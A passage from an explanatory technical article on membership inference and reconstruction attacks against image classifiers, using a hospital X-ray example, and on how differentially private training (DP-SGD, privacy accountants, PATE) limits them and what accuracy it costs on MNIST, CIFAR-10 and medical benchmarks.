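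They then convert each confidence p into log-odds, φ = ln(p/(1 − p)). Confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, while their log-odds roughly follow a bell curve. For each image, the attacker fits one normal distribution to the 128 "in" values, with mean μ_in and variance σ²_in, and another to the 128 "out" values. The last step is to query the hospital's model, convert its confidence to log-odds φ*, and compare the heights of the two curves at that point:

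Λ = N(φ*; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ*; μ_out, σ²_out)

The attacker flags the image as a member if Λ is above a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false positive rate can catch more members than a likelihood-ratio test. The attack only approximates the ideal test, because it estimates the distributions and uses a single number from the model.

The table gives an invented example with two X-rays. All four distributions have a standard deviation of 1.

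| | Unusual X-ray | Ordinary X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-odds without the X-ray | −1 (27% confident) | 5 (99.3% confident) |
| Mean log-odds with the X-ray | 4 (98% confident) | 5.5 (99.6% confident) |
| Log-odds from the hospital's model | 3 (95% confident) | 6 (99.8% confident) |
| Λ | 1,808 | 1.5 |

For the unusual X-ray, φ* is four standard deviations from the "out" mean and one from the "in" mean, so Λ = e^(16/2 − 1/2) = e^7.5, or about 1,808. An attacker who initially gave a 1% chance that the hospital had used this X-ray should now put it at 95%. For the ordinary X-ray, the same calculation raises 1% to only 1.5%. A loss threshold would wrongly rank the ordinary X-ray as more likely to have been used, because it has the lower loss.

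If the attacker flags the unusual X-ray whenever its log-odds reach 3, the attack will succeed against 84% of models trained on it and raise a false alarm for about 3 in 100,000 models trained without it. A model can therefore badly expose one patient while revealing almost nothing about most people.

Carlini and colleagues set a separate loss threshold for each CIFAR-10 image and achieved a true positive rate of 1.7% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Using log-odds and fitting normal distributions to them raised the true positive rate to 5.6%. It rose to 8.4% when they also queried the model with mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image, because the network had trained on such copies too.

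The attacker does not need any of the hospital's own data to train the shadow models. In a test with images related to CIFAR-10, the attack worked just as well when the shadow models' training data did not overlap with the target's. It was weaker when the two sets of images came from different sources, as they might if the attacker used X-rays from another hospital's machines.

### Cheaper and stronger successors

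The attack's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* that a single run on CIFAR-10 can take about six days on one A100 graphics processor. Instead of training hundreds of models without using the target, they train a small number to copy its outputs, and report better results than earlier attacks with less than 5% of the computation.

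*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) describes RMIA, which saves work by comparing the X-ray with other images. The attacker divides the hospital model's confidence on the X-ray by the average confidence of a few reference models, and does the same for many random images. The X-ray's score is the share of random images whose ratio is no higher than its own. Suppose the hospital's model is 95% confident and the reference models average 60%, a ratio of 1.58. If 99% of random images have a lower ratio, the score is 0.99, and flagging every image that scores at least 0.99 should give a false positive rate of about 1%.

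With four reference models on CIFAR-10, RMIA identified 2.9% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%, compared with 1.4% for the likelihood-ratio attack. Zarifzadeh and colleagues found that RMIA still did better with 254 models, but later comparisons found otherwise. In *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, Brännvall (2026) tested 12 combinations of dataset and network. At low false positive rates, RMIA did better with 8 models and the likelihood-ratio attack did better with 254, with the change occurring at around 32 to 64 models. The likelihood-ratio attack estimates four numbers for every image, so it needs enough models to estimate them well.

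An attacker with more computing power can repeat the attack using the results of the first round. In *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) pick out the images that are almost certainly in the training data, train new shadow models on sets that all include those images, and attack the remaining images again. On CIFAR-10, this raised the likelihood-ratio attack's true positive rate from 8.45% to 9.71% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but took about six times as much computing time. On MNIST, where most digits are easy to classify, it raised the rate from 1.23% to 2.10%.

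### How exposed are ordinary CIFAR-10 networks?

Carlini and colleagues compared the three main attacks on the same kind of CIFAR-10 network, trained without DP.

| Attack | Average accuracy | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The attacks' accuracies differ by less than five percentage points, but only the likelihood-ratio attack identifies many members with confidence. Given 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, it would correctly flag about 2,100 members and wrongly flag 25 non-members.

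How the developers train the network makes a large difference, even without DP. Jebreel and Sánchez ran the likelihood-ratio attack on CIFAR-10 networks trained in three ways. The second used stronger measures against overfitting than the first, such as more varied alterations of the training images. The third added pre-training, in which the network first learns from a large collection of public images.

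| Training | Test accuracy | Test loss ÷ training loss | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% |
| Less overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| Less overfitting and public pre-training | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |

The networks that leaked less were also more accurate, so a hospital has good reason to use both measures whatever else it does. But the measures don't guarantee protection, and 0.5% is still five times the rate of random guessing. The ratio of test loss to training loss predicted vulnerability better than the gap between training and test accuracy did. Carlini and colleagues had likewise found that some networks were 100 times as vulnerable as others with the same accuracy gap.

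These rates do not say how far an attacker can trust a flag, which also depends on how common members are among the people tested. If π is the share of members, then

share of flags that are right = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. At rates of 8.4% and 0.1%, 99% of flags are right if half the people tested are members, but only 46% if one in a hundred is. A real attacker also has to set the threshold without knowing the target's members. Under this restriction, Jebreel and Sánchez aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001% on their less overfitted network, but the actual rate averaged 0.033%. About 91% of flags were right when one image in ten was a member, and 67% when one in a hundred was.

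They also found that the set of images flagged at such low rates changed considerably when they repeated the training and the attack. A hospital therefore could not run the attack once, delete the flagged X-rays and assume that the remaining patients were safe.

### Reconstructing images from a finished model

Membership inference requires the attacker to have a copy of the image already, whereas reconstruction recovers all or part of training images the attacker doesn't have. An attacker targeting a finished model works from its weights or outputs rather than from gradients intercepted during training.

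Carlini and colleagues distinguish extraction, which recovers individual training examples, from model inversion, which recovers general features of a class. Inverting the hospital's model might produce an image of a typical enlarged heart that belongs to no particular patient. Inversion is more dangerous for a face-recognition model, where each class is one person and the result may look like that person.

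Extraction often relies on membership inference. The attacker generates many candidate images and uses a membership test to pick out those that were in the training data. This test needs a very low false positive rate. If ten of a million candidates are training images, a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 1,000 others.

In 2023, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used this approach on diffusion models, which generate pictures, and recovered more than a thousand training images, including photographs of individual people. A classifier returns only class probabilities, so the attacker has to search for the images. Such attacks have recovered recognisable training images mainly from classifiers trained on very few examples.

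## How does differentially private training work, and why does it cost accuracy?

Membership inference succeeds when one image noticeably changes the finished model. DP-SGD, the method in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016), limits the influence of each image and adds noise at every step of training. Training normally and adding noise only to the final weights would work poorly, because there is usually no useful bound on how far one X-ray can move a neural network's weights over a whole training run. Abadi and colleagues point out that noise sized for the worst case would ruin the model.

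### One step of DP-SGD

A step of DP-SGD goes as follows:

1. Draw a random batch. Each of the N training images enters it independently with probability q, so the batch holds about B = qN images.
2. Calculate a separate gradient gᵢ for each image in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length ‖gᵢ‖ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction.
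4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
5. Divide by B and update the weights as in ordinary SGD.

As a formula, the update is

θ ← θ − η · (1/B) · [ Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ]

Suppose a network has only two weights and C = 1. Clipping scales an image's gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, down to (0.6, 0.8). It leaves another image's gradient of (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, unchanged. The first image then has twice as much influence as the second, instead of ten times as much.

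With clipping, adding or removing one X-ray changes the sum by at most C. This is at most one standard deviation of the noise when σ = 1 and a quarter of one when σ = 4, so an attacker who sees the noisy sum can't reliably tell whether the X-ray contributed. Ordinary training sometimes clips only the batch average for stability, but this would not give the same protection, because one very large gradient could still determine the direction of the average.

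Noise is added to the gradient for every weight, even if the X-rays provide little information about that weight. In a network with a million weights, with σ = 1 and C = 1, the noise has a length of about √1,000,000 = 1,000. Dividing by the batch size reduces this to 3.9 for a batch of 256 and 0.24 for a batch of 4,096. By comparison, the average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1, and less if they point in different directions.

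Training can make progress even when the noise is larger than the signal, because noise from different steps partly cancels. If the signal kept its full length and direction for 100 steps, it would add up to 100, while the noise from batches of 256 would add up to only about 39. But increasing the batch size from 256 to 4,096 uses more of the privacy budget at each step, because each X-ray is 16 times as likely to be included.

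Clipping also takes extra time and memory because it needs a separate gradient for each example, a drawback that *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) notes. For a model with a million weights, at four bytes per number, the separate gradients for 4,096 images take up about 16 gigabytes, while their sum takes up 4 megabytes. Abadi and colleagues therefore process a large batch in small pieces and add the noise once at the end.

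### Adding up the privacy loss

An X-ray outside the batch has no effect on that step, and the attacker doesn't know which images were in the batch. This makes the guarantee stronger, an effect known as amplification by sampling. If a step has a privacy cost of ε₀ for an image that is certain to be in the batch, random sampling lowers the cost to

ln(1 + q · (e^ε₀ − 1))

With ε₀ = 1 and q = 1%, the cost of the step falls from 1 to 0.017.

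Training takes thousands of steps, and simple composition adds up their ε values. This is safe but very pessimistic, because it assumes that the attacker is extremely lucky at every step. A better method tracks the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probability with the X-ray and its probability without it. The loss is positive when the outcome suggests that the X-ray was used and negative when it suggests the opposite, so positive and negative values partly cancel over many steps.

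With Gaussian noise and an X-ray that takes part in every step, the privacy loss per step follows a bell curve with mean 1/(2σ²) and standard deviation 1/σ. For σ = 100, these are 0.00005 and 0.01. Over 10,000 steps, the mean grows 10,000-fold to 0.5, but the standard deviation grows only √10,000-fold to 1, so the total loss has about a 3-in-a-million chance of exceeding 5. A single step's loss has the same chance of exceeding 0.045, and adding up 10,000 losses of that size would give 450.

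A privacy accountant is a program that does this calculation for a real training run. It takes q, σ, the number of steps and δ, and returns ε. Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant, which tracks averages of powers of e^(privacy loss). The logarithms of these averages add up from step to step. Abadi and colleagues compared this accountant with the best general composition rule of the time, for q = 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

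| Steps | ε by the earlier rule | ε by the moments accountant |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (100 passes through the data) | 9.34 | 1.26 |
| 40,000 (400 passes) | 24.22 | 2.55 |

The two columns describe the same training runs, with the same noise and models. The reported ε is an upper bound on the privacy loss, and a tighter calculation brings it closer to the true value without making the model more private.

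Later accountants calculate the distribution of the total privacy loss numerically. Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, obtained upper and lower bounds on ε that almost coincide. These bounds showed that the Rényi accountant, the successor to the moments accountant, had overestimated ε considerably. They also found that a popular approximation could report an ε well below the true one, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

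A new method can look better than an older one because it reports a smaller ε, even when only the accountant has changed. Mokhtari and colleagues therefore ask researchers to name the accountant they used. Developers can also use a tighter accountant to improve accuracy, since it lets them add less noise for the same ε. *Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD* (2022) reports that this improved models at every privacy level tested, with the largest gains at small ε.

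The result also depends on how the batches are drawn and on what counts as a neighbouring dataset. Abadi and colleagues assumed independent sampling in their proof, but for efficiency they instead shuffled the images and cut them into batches. *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (Bok, 2026) studies batches of fixed size and datasets that differ by replacing one record. A replacement can change the sum of clipped gradients by 2C, because one gradient leaves and another enters. In this setting, a new Rényi bound sometimes gives a smaller ε than the numerical accountants, which researchers had generally considered the tightest available.

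### Where the accuracy goes

*Curvature-Aware Clipping* (2026) bounds how close a variant of DP-SGD gets to a point where the loss stops falling. One term in the bound shrinks as training takes more steps, another grows with the noise and the number of weights, and a third comes from clipping. A lower learning rate reduces the noise term, but training then needs more steps, and each step uses some of the privacy budget.

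Clipping can pull a model towards the wrong answer even without any noise. Chen, Wu and Hong (2020), in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD*, give an example in which the model is a single number x, trained to minimise its squared distance from the points −3, −3 and 9. The best x is the mean, 1, where the three gradients are 4, 4 and −8 and sum to zero. Clipped to length 1, they become 1, 1 and −1, which average 1/3, so training moves x away from the optimum. x settles at −2.5, near the two points at −3.

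Privacy requires limiting how much outliers influence the model, which can make it worse at recognising rare cases. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies in which private training reduced accuracy for under-represented groups.

For most images, the bias from clipping seems modest. Chen and colleagues found that on two real datasets the gradients soon became roughly symmetric around their average, so clipping errors on opposite sides tended to cancel. *Bias-Aware Minimisation* (2023) separates the error into a change in the average gradient's length and a change in its direction. Adjusting the learning rate can compensate only for the change in length.

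The noise is proportional to C, so lowering C reduces the noise but distorts the gradients more. De and colleagues point to earlier findings that many small values of C work about equally well if the learning rate is adjusted. They take this as a sign that reducing noise matters more than avoiding the bias caused by distorting the gradients.

The noise problem grows with the size of the model, since the length of the noise is proportional to the square root of the number of weights. Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues (2023), in *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?*, state a lower limit for a much simpler task, estimating the mean of n vectors with p entries each. In the worst case, any differentially private method has an error of at least the order of

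p/(ε²n²) + 1/n

and without privacy only the 1/n remains. With p = 1,000,000, n = 50,000 and ε = 1, and ignoring constant factors, the privacy term is 0.0004, or 20 times the ordinary error of 0.00002. At ε = 8 it falls to about 0.000006, less than the ordinary error. Doubling the number of images divides the privacy term by four.

This limit led many researchers to expect large networks to do badly under DP-SGD. De and colleagues found that large networks can do well with careful tuning, and that the best depth increases with ε. A small network is still better for a very tight privacy budget.

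Private training also has to stop earlier. At a fixed ε, σ must grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many steps require about twice the noise. With batches of 4,096 CIFAR-10 images and ε = 8, De and colleagues got the best accuracy at around 2,500 steps. Training for longer made the network worse even on its training images, whereas in ordinary training more steps almost always improve the fit to those images.

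Finally, DP-SGD rules out batch normalisation, which until recently was part of almost every image network. Batch normalisation makes deep networks much easier to train by rescaling the values inside the network using their mean and spread across the batch. This lets one X-ray affect the gradients of all the other images in the batch, so clipping that X-ray's own gradient no longer limits its influence.

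### Why the standard remedies work

De and colleagues started from a 40-layer network without batch normalisation and added remedies one at a time. At ε = 8, these raised its accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 training images from 50.8% to 79.7%. Group normalisation gave the largest gain, 15.5 percentage points. It restores much of the benefit of batch normalisation but rescales groups of values within a single image, which keeps the images independent of each other.

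Large batches also helped. Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024), in *Subsampling is not Magic*, split the randomness of the averaged gradient into the privacy noise and the variation from sampling the images. At a fixed ε and number of steps, a larger batch (larger q) requires a larger σ. They proved that over very many steps σ must rise in proportion to q, so the averaged privacy noise stays the same and only the sampling variation shrinks. With fewer steps, the averaged privacy noise falls as well.

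The drop from 3.9 to 0.24 in the earlier example assumed that σ stayed at 1. Keeping ε the same would require a larger σ, which would cancel part of that drop, or nearly all of it in a very long training run. Räisä and colleagues conclude that sampling small batches saves computation but does not improve accuracy for a given ε.

Very large batches can also reduce accuracy. *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD* (2024) reports that accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, fell as the batch grew, even though the number of steps and the averaged noise stayed constant. The randomness of small batches may itself help training.

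A larger dataset avoids this trade-off between noise and sampling. The privacy accounting depends on the sampling rate q but not on the dataset size N, so a hospital with ten times as many X-rays can use batches ten times as large at the same ε and δ. The noise in the averaged gradient then falls to a tenth.

Non-private training usually uses one mirrored or shifted copy of each image. Under DP-SGD this reduced accuracy, probably because the alterations add more randomness to the gradient. De and colleagues instead made 16 such copies of each image, averaged their gradients, and clipped the average, which raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points. The extra copies take more computing time but don't weaken the privacy guarantee, because each image still contributes a vector no longer than C. Clipping each copy separately would have let one image contribute up to 16C.

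Averaging the weights from many training steps removes some of their noise. This uses no extra privacy budget, because DP-SGD's guarantee covers the weights from every step and averaging them is post-processing.

Another approach is to train fewer weights. A ScatterNet turns an image into features with fixed mathematical filters, so only a small classifier needs training on the private data. This takes few steps and little noise, but the fixed filters limit what the model can learn. One such model reached only about 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 even without privacy, according to De and colleagues, and larger networks overtook it from ε = 3 upwards.

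Public pre-training also provides ready-made features, and it helps private training far more than it helps ordinary training. In a text-generation task cited by Ganesh and colleagues, it raised the quality score by 4 points without privacy and by 39 points at ε = 8. They suggest that training has two phases. If the loss is pictured as a landscape with many valleys, some deeper than others, the early steps determine which valley the model enters and the later steps move it towards the bottom. The slope at the start may be gentle, so noise can easily send the model into a poor valley. Pre-training on public data can complete the first phase without noise, leaving only the second to the private data.

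To test this, Ganesh and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 network a fixed amount of training on public data, or on private data with little noise, and varied when that training took place. The network did best when all of it came at the beginning. In a speech-recognition experiment, a model pre-trained on public data and fine-tuned privately ended in the same valley of the loss landscape as a model trained entirely without privacy, while a fully private model ended in a different one.

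Not all of these remedies carry over to medical images. When Mokhtari and colleagues repeated the sequence at ε = 3, extra copies and larger batches usually helped on chest X-rays but not on retinal photographs. Larger batches may have failed there because the retinal collection is much smaller, so a fixed number of passes through the data left too few training steps. Every experiment a hospital runs on its private images also uses some of its privacy budget. De and colleagues don't include the privacy loss from tuning in their reported ε.

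### PATE: learning from a noisy vote

In *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) proposed PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), which adds noise to models' votes instead of to gradients. The hospital divides its X-rays into separate parts and trains an ordinary model, a "teacher", on each part. Every teacher then diagnoses each of a set of unlabelled public X-rays, and each diagnosis counts as a vote. The hospital adds random noise to the vote count of each class and gives the image the label with the highest noisy count. A "student" model learns from these labelled public images, and the hospital releases only the student.

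Each private X-ray influences one teacher, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 250 teachers vote and the noise in each count has a scale of 20. If they vote 240 to 10 for "enlarged", the noise reverses the result about once in 30,000 times, and a single changed vote makes almost no difference. If they vote 130 to 120, the noise reverses the result 38% of the time. When more teachers agree, the label is more reliable and the privacy loss is smaller.

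With this amount of noise, the privacy loss per label is at most ε = 0.1, however the teachers vote. For 100 labels, simple composition gives a total of ε = 10, and Papernot and colleagues calculated 5.80 with a tighter rule. Accounting for how much the teachers actually agreed reduced the total to 2.04 for a student trained on MNIST. But this figure depends on the private votes, so publishing it can reveal a little about them.

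*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) improved the voting by using Gaussian noise, which helps when there are many classes, and by checking for consensus before answering. The confident version of this method does not label images on which the teachers disagree, which saves privacy budget for labels that are likely to be right (*Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, 2025).

The privacy budget covers the labels used to train the student, so users can query the finished student without limit, as they can with a DP-SGD model. The teachers themselves are unprotected, so they must stay secret.

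PATE suits a hospital that has many private images, a good supply of similar public ones, and a task that a model can learn from a small share of the data. It works with any learning algorithm, including decision trees, which have no gradients to clip, and the teachers can use batch normalisation. PATE can also easily protect patients instead of single images, because a patient's X-rays can change only one vote if they all go to the same teacher.

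DP-SGD is the better choice when there are no suitable public images or when splitting the data would make the teachers too weak. Dividing MNIST's 60,000 training images among 250 teachers gives each one 240 digits, enough to learn a fair amount about handwriting. CIFAR-10 would give each teacher 200 pictures, or about 20 per class, and the teachers would often disagree.

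## How much accuracy does differential privacy cost on real benchmarks?

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, DP can reduce accuracy by nearly 40 percentage points or by only half a point, depending mainly on whether the network was first trained on public images. Results therefore need to be grouped by whether the researchers used no public data, the labelled photographs of ImageNet, or any public data they could get, including billions of images scraped from the web. All MNIST and CIFAR-10 results here use δ = 10⁻⁵.

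### MNIST

In 2016, Abadi and colleagues used a differentially private method to compress each digit image from 784 pixels to 60 numbers, then trained a small network with one hidden layer. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, a more recent study of which published gains hold up, Bao and Bindschaedler trained a Wide-ResNet, a common type of image network, 500 times at each privacy level.

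| MNIST, no public data | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | Without DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abadi and colleagues | 90% | – | 95% | – | 97% | 98.3% |
| Bao and Bindschaedler (average) | – | 96.8% | – | 98.3% | 98.5% | 99.2% |

The accuracy losses look small because almost every digit is easy to classify. In the newer experiment, going from no differential privacy to ε = 1 raises the number of errors on the 10,000 test digits from 83 to 320.

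### CIFAR-10 without public data

Abadi and colleagues also reported 67%, 70% and 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, 4 and 8, against about 80% for the same set-up without DP. They had first trained the network's lower layers on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, which they treated as public.

In 2021, Tramèr and Boneh reached 69.3% accuracy at ε = 3 without public data by training a small network on the fixed ScatterNet filters. A year later, De and colleagues did better at looser budgets with a 40-layer Wide-ResNet and the remedies from the previous section. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) cites an accuracy of over 95% for that network without privacy. DP therefore lowered De and colleagues' accuracy by about 14 points at ε = 8 and 38 at ε = 1.

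| CIFAR-10, no public data | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | Without DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh, as rerun by Bao and Bindschaedler | 60.9% | 67.0% | 69.7% | 72.4% | – |
| De and colleagues | 56.8% | 65.9% | 73.5% | 81.4% | over 95% |
| Tang and colleagues | 72.3% | – | – | – | – |
| DP-MicroAdam | – | 50.5% | 62.2% | 71.4% | – |
| Wide-ResNet, average of 500 runs | 42.5% | – | 60.2% | 66.6% | 77.6% |

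Only the last row has a non-private score from the same experiment. Accuracy there falls by 35 points at ε = 1 and by 11 at ε = 8. But the non-private score of 77.6% is poor for CIFAR-10, so the true loss is probably larger.

Tang and colleagues pre-trained a network without using anyone's data, by training it on patterns generated by random processes. They then trained it on the private images. At ε = 1, its accuracy was more than 15 points higher than De and colleagues had achieved, and Bao and Bindschaedler got almost the same result (72.5%) when they repeated the experiment.

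*DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) changes the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Ordinary training often uses Adam, which sets each weight's step size from an estimate of how large its past gradients were. DP noise inflates these estimates, so all the weights end up with similar step sizes and Adam loses its advantage. DP-MicroAdam updates only the weights with the largest noisy gradients, around 1% of them at each step, and stores the remaining gradients for later. As stored gradients are added together over time, the real signal builds up and the noise tends to cancel.

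On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, DP-MicroAdam scored 71.4%, only 0.4 points more than plain DP-SGD on the same 16-layer network. At ε = 2, DP-SGD did better. DP-MicroAdam's main advantage is that it works with default settings, which saves tuning. On ImageNet, it scored 38.1% at ε = 8, compared with 32.4% for De and colleagues, although the two used different networks. Hudişteanu and colleagues put the best published result at 39.2%, which took much more tuning.

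### Protecting the images but not their labels

Rao and colleagues report far higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 without public data: 83.0% at ε = 1, 88.2% at ε = 4 and 88.6% at ε = 8, against 92.4% for the same network without DP. On MNIST they report 99.37% at ε = 1, which is 0.14 points below the score without DP. Their guarantee covers only the images, because they assume the labels are public.

The method adds randomness to the network's outputs during training. For each image, the network produces ten probabilities, one per class. The method replaces them with ten random probabilities drawn from a distribution that depends on the originals. It then calculates the loss from these and the true label and updates the weights as usual. It does not clip gradients, so a pass through CIFAR-10 took about 30 seconds, compared with 60 for DP-SGD.

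In the hospital's case, the label is the diagnosis, often the most sensitive part of the record. Rao and colleagues suggest that diagnoses may already be available through public health registries. Where that is true, protecting only the X-ray may be enough, but otherwise the method leaves the diagnosis unprotected.

It is hard to tell how much accuracy a model gains from the weaker guarantee, which protects only the images and not their labels. The comparison with De and colleagues suggests a gain of 26 points at ε = 1, but Tang and colleagues had already closed more than half of that gap while protecting both images and labels. An earlier method by Monir and Ghinita, which also protects only the images, reached 78.4% at ε = 4, about 5 points more than De and colleagues.

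The proof behind the new method also appears to have a gap. It treats the weight update as post-processing, on the grounds that the update uses only the randomised probabilities and the public labels. But the gradient depends on the image as well. In a network with a single layer, the gradient for the weight that connects pixel k to class j is

∂ℓ/∂wⱼₖ = (∂ℓ/∂zⱼ) · xₖ

where zⱼ is the network's score for class j and xₖ is the brightness of the pixel. The randomness affects the first factor, while xₖ is the true pixel value. Deeper networks multiply such terms layer by layer, so the image still enters the update without protection. DP-SGD avoids this problem by clipping and adding noise to the gradient itself. In at least one experiment, Rao and colleagues also used batch normalisation, which DP-SGD has to avoid. Unless someone can repair the proof, the stated ε is not a reliable guarantee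 for a published model, and these scores do not belong in the same ranking as those of DP-SGD.

### CIFAR-10 with ImageNet pre-training

Pre-training on ImageNet removes most of the accuracy loss. The first row below comes from De and colleagues' Wide-ResNet, and the other two come from vision transformers, newer networks that process an image as a set of patches.

| CIFAR-10, ImageNet pre-training | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | Without DP |
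|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De and colleagues | 94.7% | 95.4% | 96.1% | 96.7% | – |
| Bao and Bindschaedler (average of 500 runs) | 97.8% | – | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| DP-MicroAdam, largest network | – | – | – | 97.1% | 98.5% |

(Later papers quote some of De and colleagues' scores slightly differently, by up to 0.4 points.)

How much accuracy a model loses to DP depends on the size of the pre-trained network and the number of classes. At ε = 8, the smallest of the three networks that Hudişteanu and colleagues fine-tuned lost 4.7 points and the largest lost 1.4. On CIFAR-100, the largest network lost 6.9 points, falling from 90.5% to 83.6%. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but only a tenth as many per class, so the network has fewer examples from which to learn each class despite the noise.

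Pre-training also reduces the relative slowdown from DP. On one A100 graphics processor, Bao and Bindschaedler needed 91 seconds for three passes through CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD from scratch and 11 seconds without privacy, a slowdown by a factor of 8.5. Fine-tuning a pre-trained network took 571 seconds with DP and 389 without, a factor of 1.5.

These scores provide little evidence about accuracy on data that look unlike ImageNet. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both consist of everyday objects and animals, so a network trained on ImageNet has already learned most of the features it needs for CIFAR-10.

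### Pre-training on images from the web

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings*, avoid DP-SGD. They use CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the internet, to turn each private image into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that describes its content. Similar images have similar embeddings. For each class, a differentially private algorithm sorts the embeddings into clusters and estimates, with added noise, each cluster's centre, spread and size.

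The researchers can sample as many artificial embeddings as they want from these noisy clusters, then train an ordinary small network to classify them. Both steps are post-processing, so neither uses any more of the privacy budget. A hospital could train more models on the same artificial data without weakening the guarantee, whereas every new run of DP-SGD uses more of the budget. Like De and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues don't include the privacy loss from tuning in their ε.

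| Private data | ε | Clustered embeddings | Earlier private result | Best without DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 97.0% | 96.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 80.5% | 81.8% | 96.1% |
| CAMELYON17 | 10 | 93.1% | 91.1% | 95.7% |

CAMELYON17 tests whether a model can detect the spread of breast cancer in tissue images. The result on it is the most encouraging of the three because these images differ greatly from ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, a much stronger privacy guarantee (ε = 1) lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, to 96.6%.

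On CIFAR-10, at least, a good network pre-trained on ImageNet is enough to beat the result that Zhou and colleagues describe as a new record. Bao and Bindschaedler fine-tuned vision transformers with only ImageNet as public data and got higher accuracy at every ε the two have in common.

The advantage of unlimited public data is clearer on larger tasks. De and colleagues treated ImageNet itself as the private data. At ε = 8, they reached 32.4% accuracy when training from scratch and 86.7% after pre-training on JFT-4B, a collection of about four billion images that Google has not released.

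### Is "public" data free of privacy cost?

In all these results, ε bounds only what the model reveals about the private images. The model can memorise the public images without increasing ε. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini question whether this is a fair way to describe the privacy of a model pre-trained on scraped web data.

For example, a patient may have posted a photograph of a scar for a support group, or someone else may have posted it without asking. Either way, a web crawler can reach the photograph, but the patient has not agreed to its use in training. The attack on diffusion models described earlier shows that the danger is real. A company that fine-tunes one of these models at ε = 1 and calls the result "private" may mislead people whose pictures were in the pretraining data.

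The guarantee for the private images also assumes that the pre-training data do not include them. Zhou and colleagues write that CLIP learned from "unspecified image-text pairs scoured from the internet", so outsiders cannot check this assumption. If one of the hospital's X-rays had appeared in an online article and ended up in that collection, ε would not limit what the model reveals about that X-ray.

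The argument for leaving public data out of the privacy accounting starts from the definition of DP, which covers only the records in the private dataset. The guarantee holds whatever the model learned beforehand, provided the public and private datasets are separate. The people in the scraped images are already exposed to anyone who downloads the pre-trained model, and a hospital that fine-tunes it adds little to their exposure. If the hospital refused to use the model, those images would still be in the pre-training data, and the hospital's own patients could be left with a much less accurate classifier.

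Both arguments can be right because they concern different people. To be accurate, a privacy statement would have to specify who is protected, as in "ε = 1 for the hospital's patients, no guarantee for anyone in the pre-training data", instead of giving only "ε = 1".

Mokhtari and colleagues address the problem by reporting results separately for each kind of public data. Their public leaderboard for private image classification records the pre-training data along with ε, δ and the privacy accountant. It marks new entries as unverified until someone reproduces the score and checks the privacy proof. It also lists zero-shot scores from models that never trained on the private images, which means ε = 0. Training on the private images is only worthwhile if the resulting model beats the zero-shot score of a public model.

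Some public data avoid the dispute. Bao and Bindschaedler repeated Tang and colleagues' experiment with random patterns and also tried pre-training on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images. With EuroSAT, the network reached 70.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, less than 2 points below the score with random patterns. On PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, both kinds of pre-training gave about 90.6%. On CIFAR-10, both fall well short of the 97.8% reached with ImageNet pre-training.

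### Chest X-rays and retinal photographs

Mokhtari and colleagues used two medical datasets to test whether progress on CIFAR-10 carries over to data that needs protection. On CheXpert, models detect five conditions in chest X-rays, including an enlarged heart. On EyePACS, they grade eye damage from diabetes on a scale from 0 to 4. EyePACS has 35,126 training images, about a sixth as many as CheXpert. All the models trained for 20 passes through the data in batches of 1,024, with the clipping limit tuned for each model and three runs per setting. δ was 10⁻⁶ for CheXpert and 10⁻⁵ for EyePACS.

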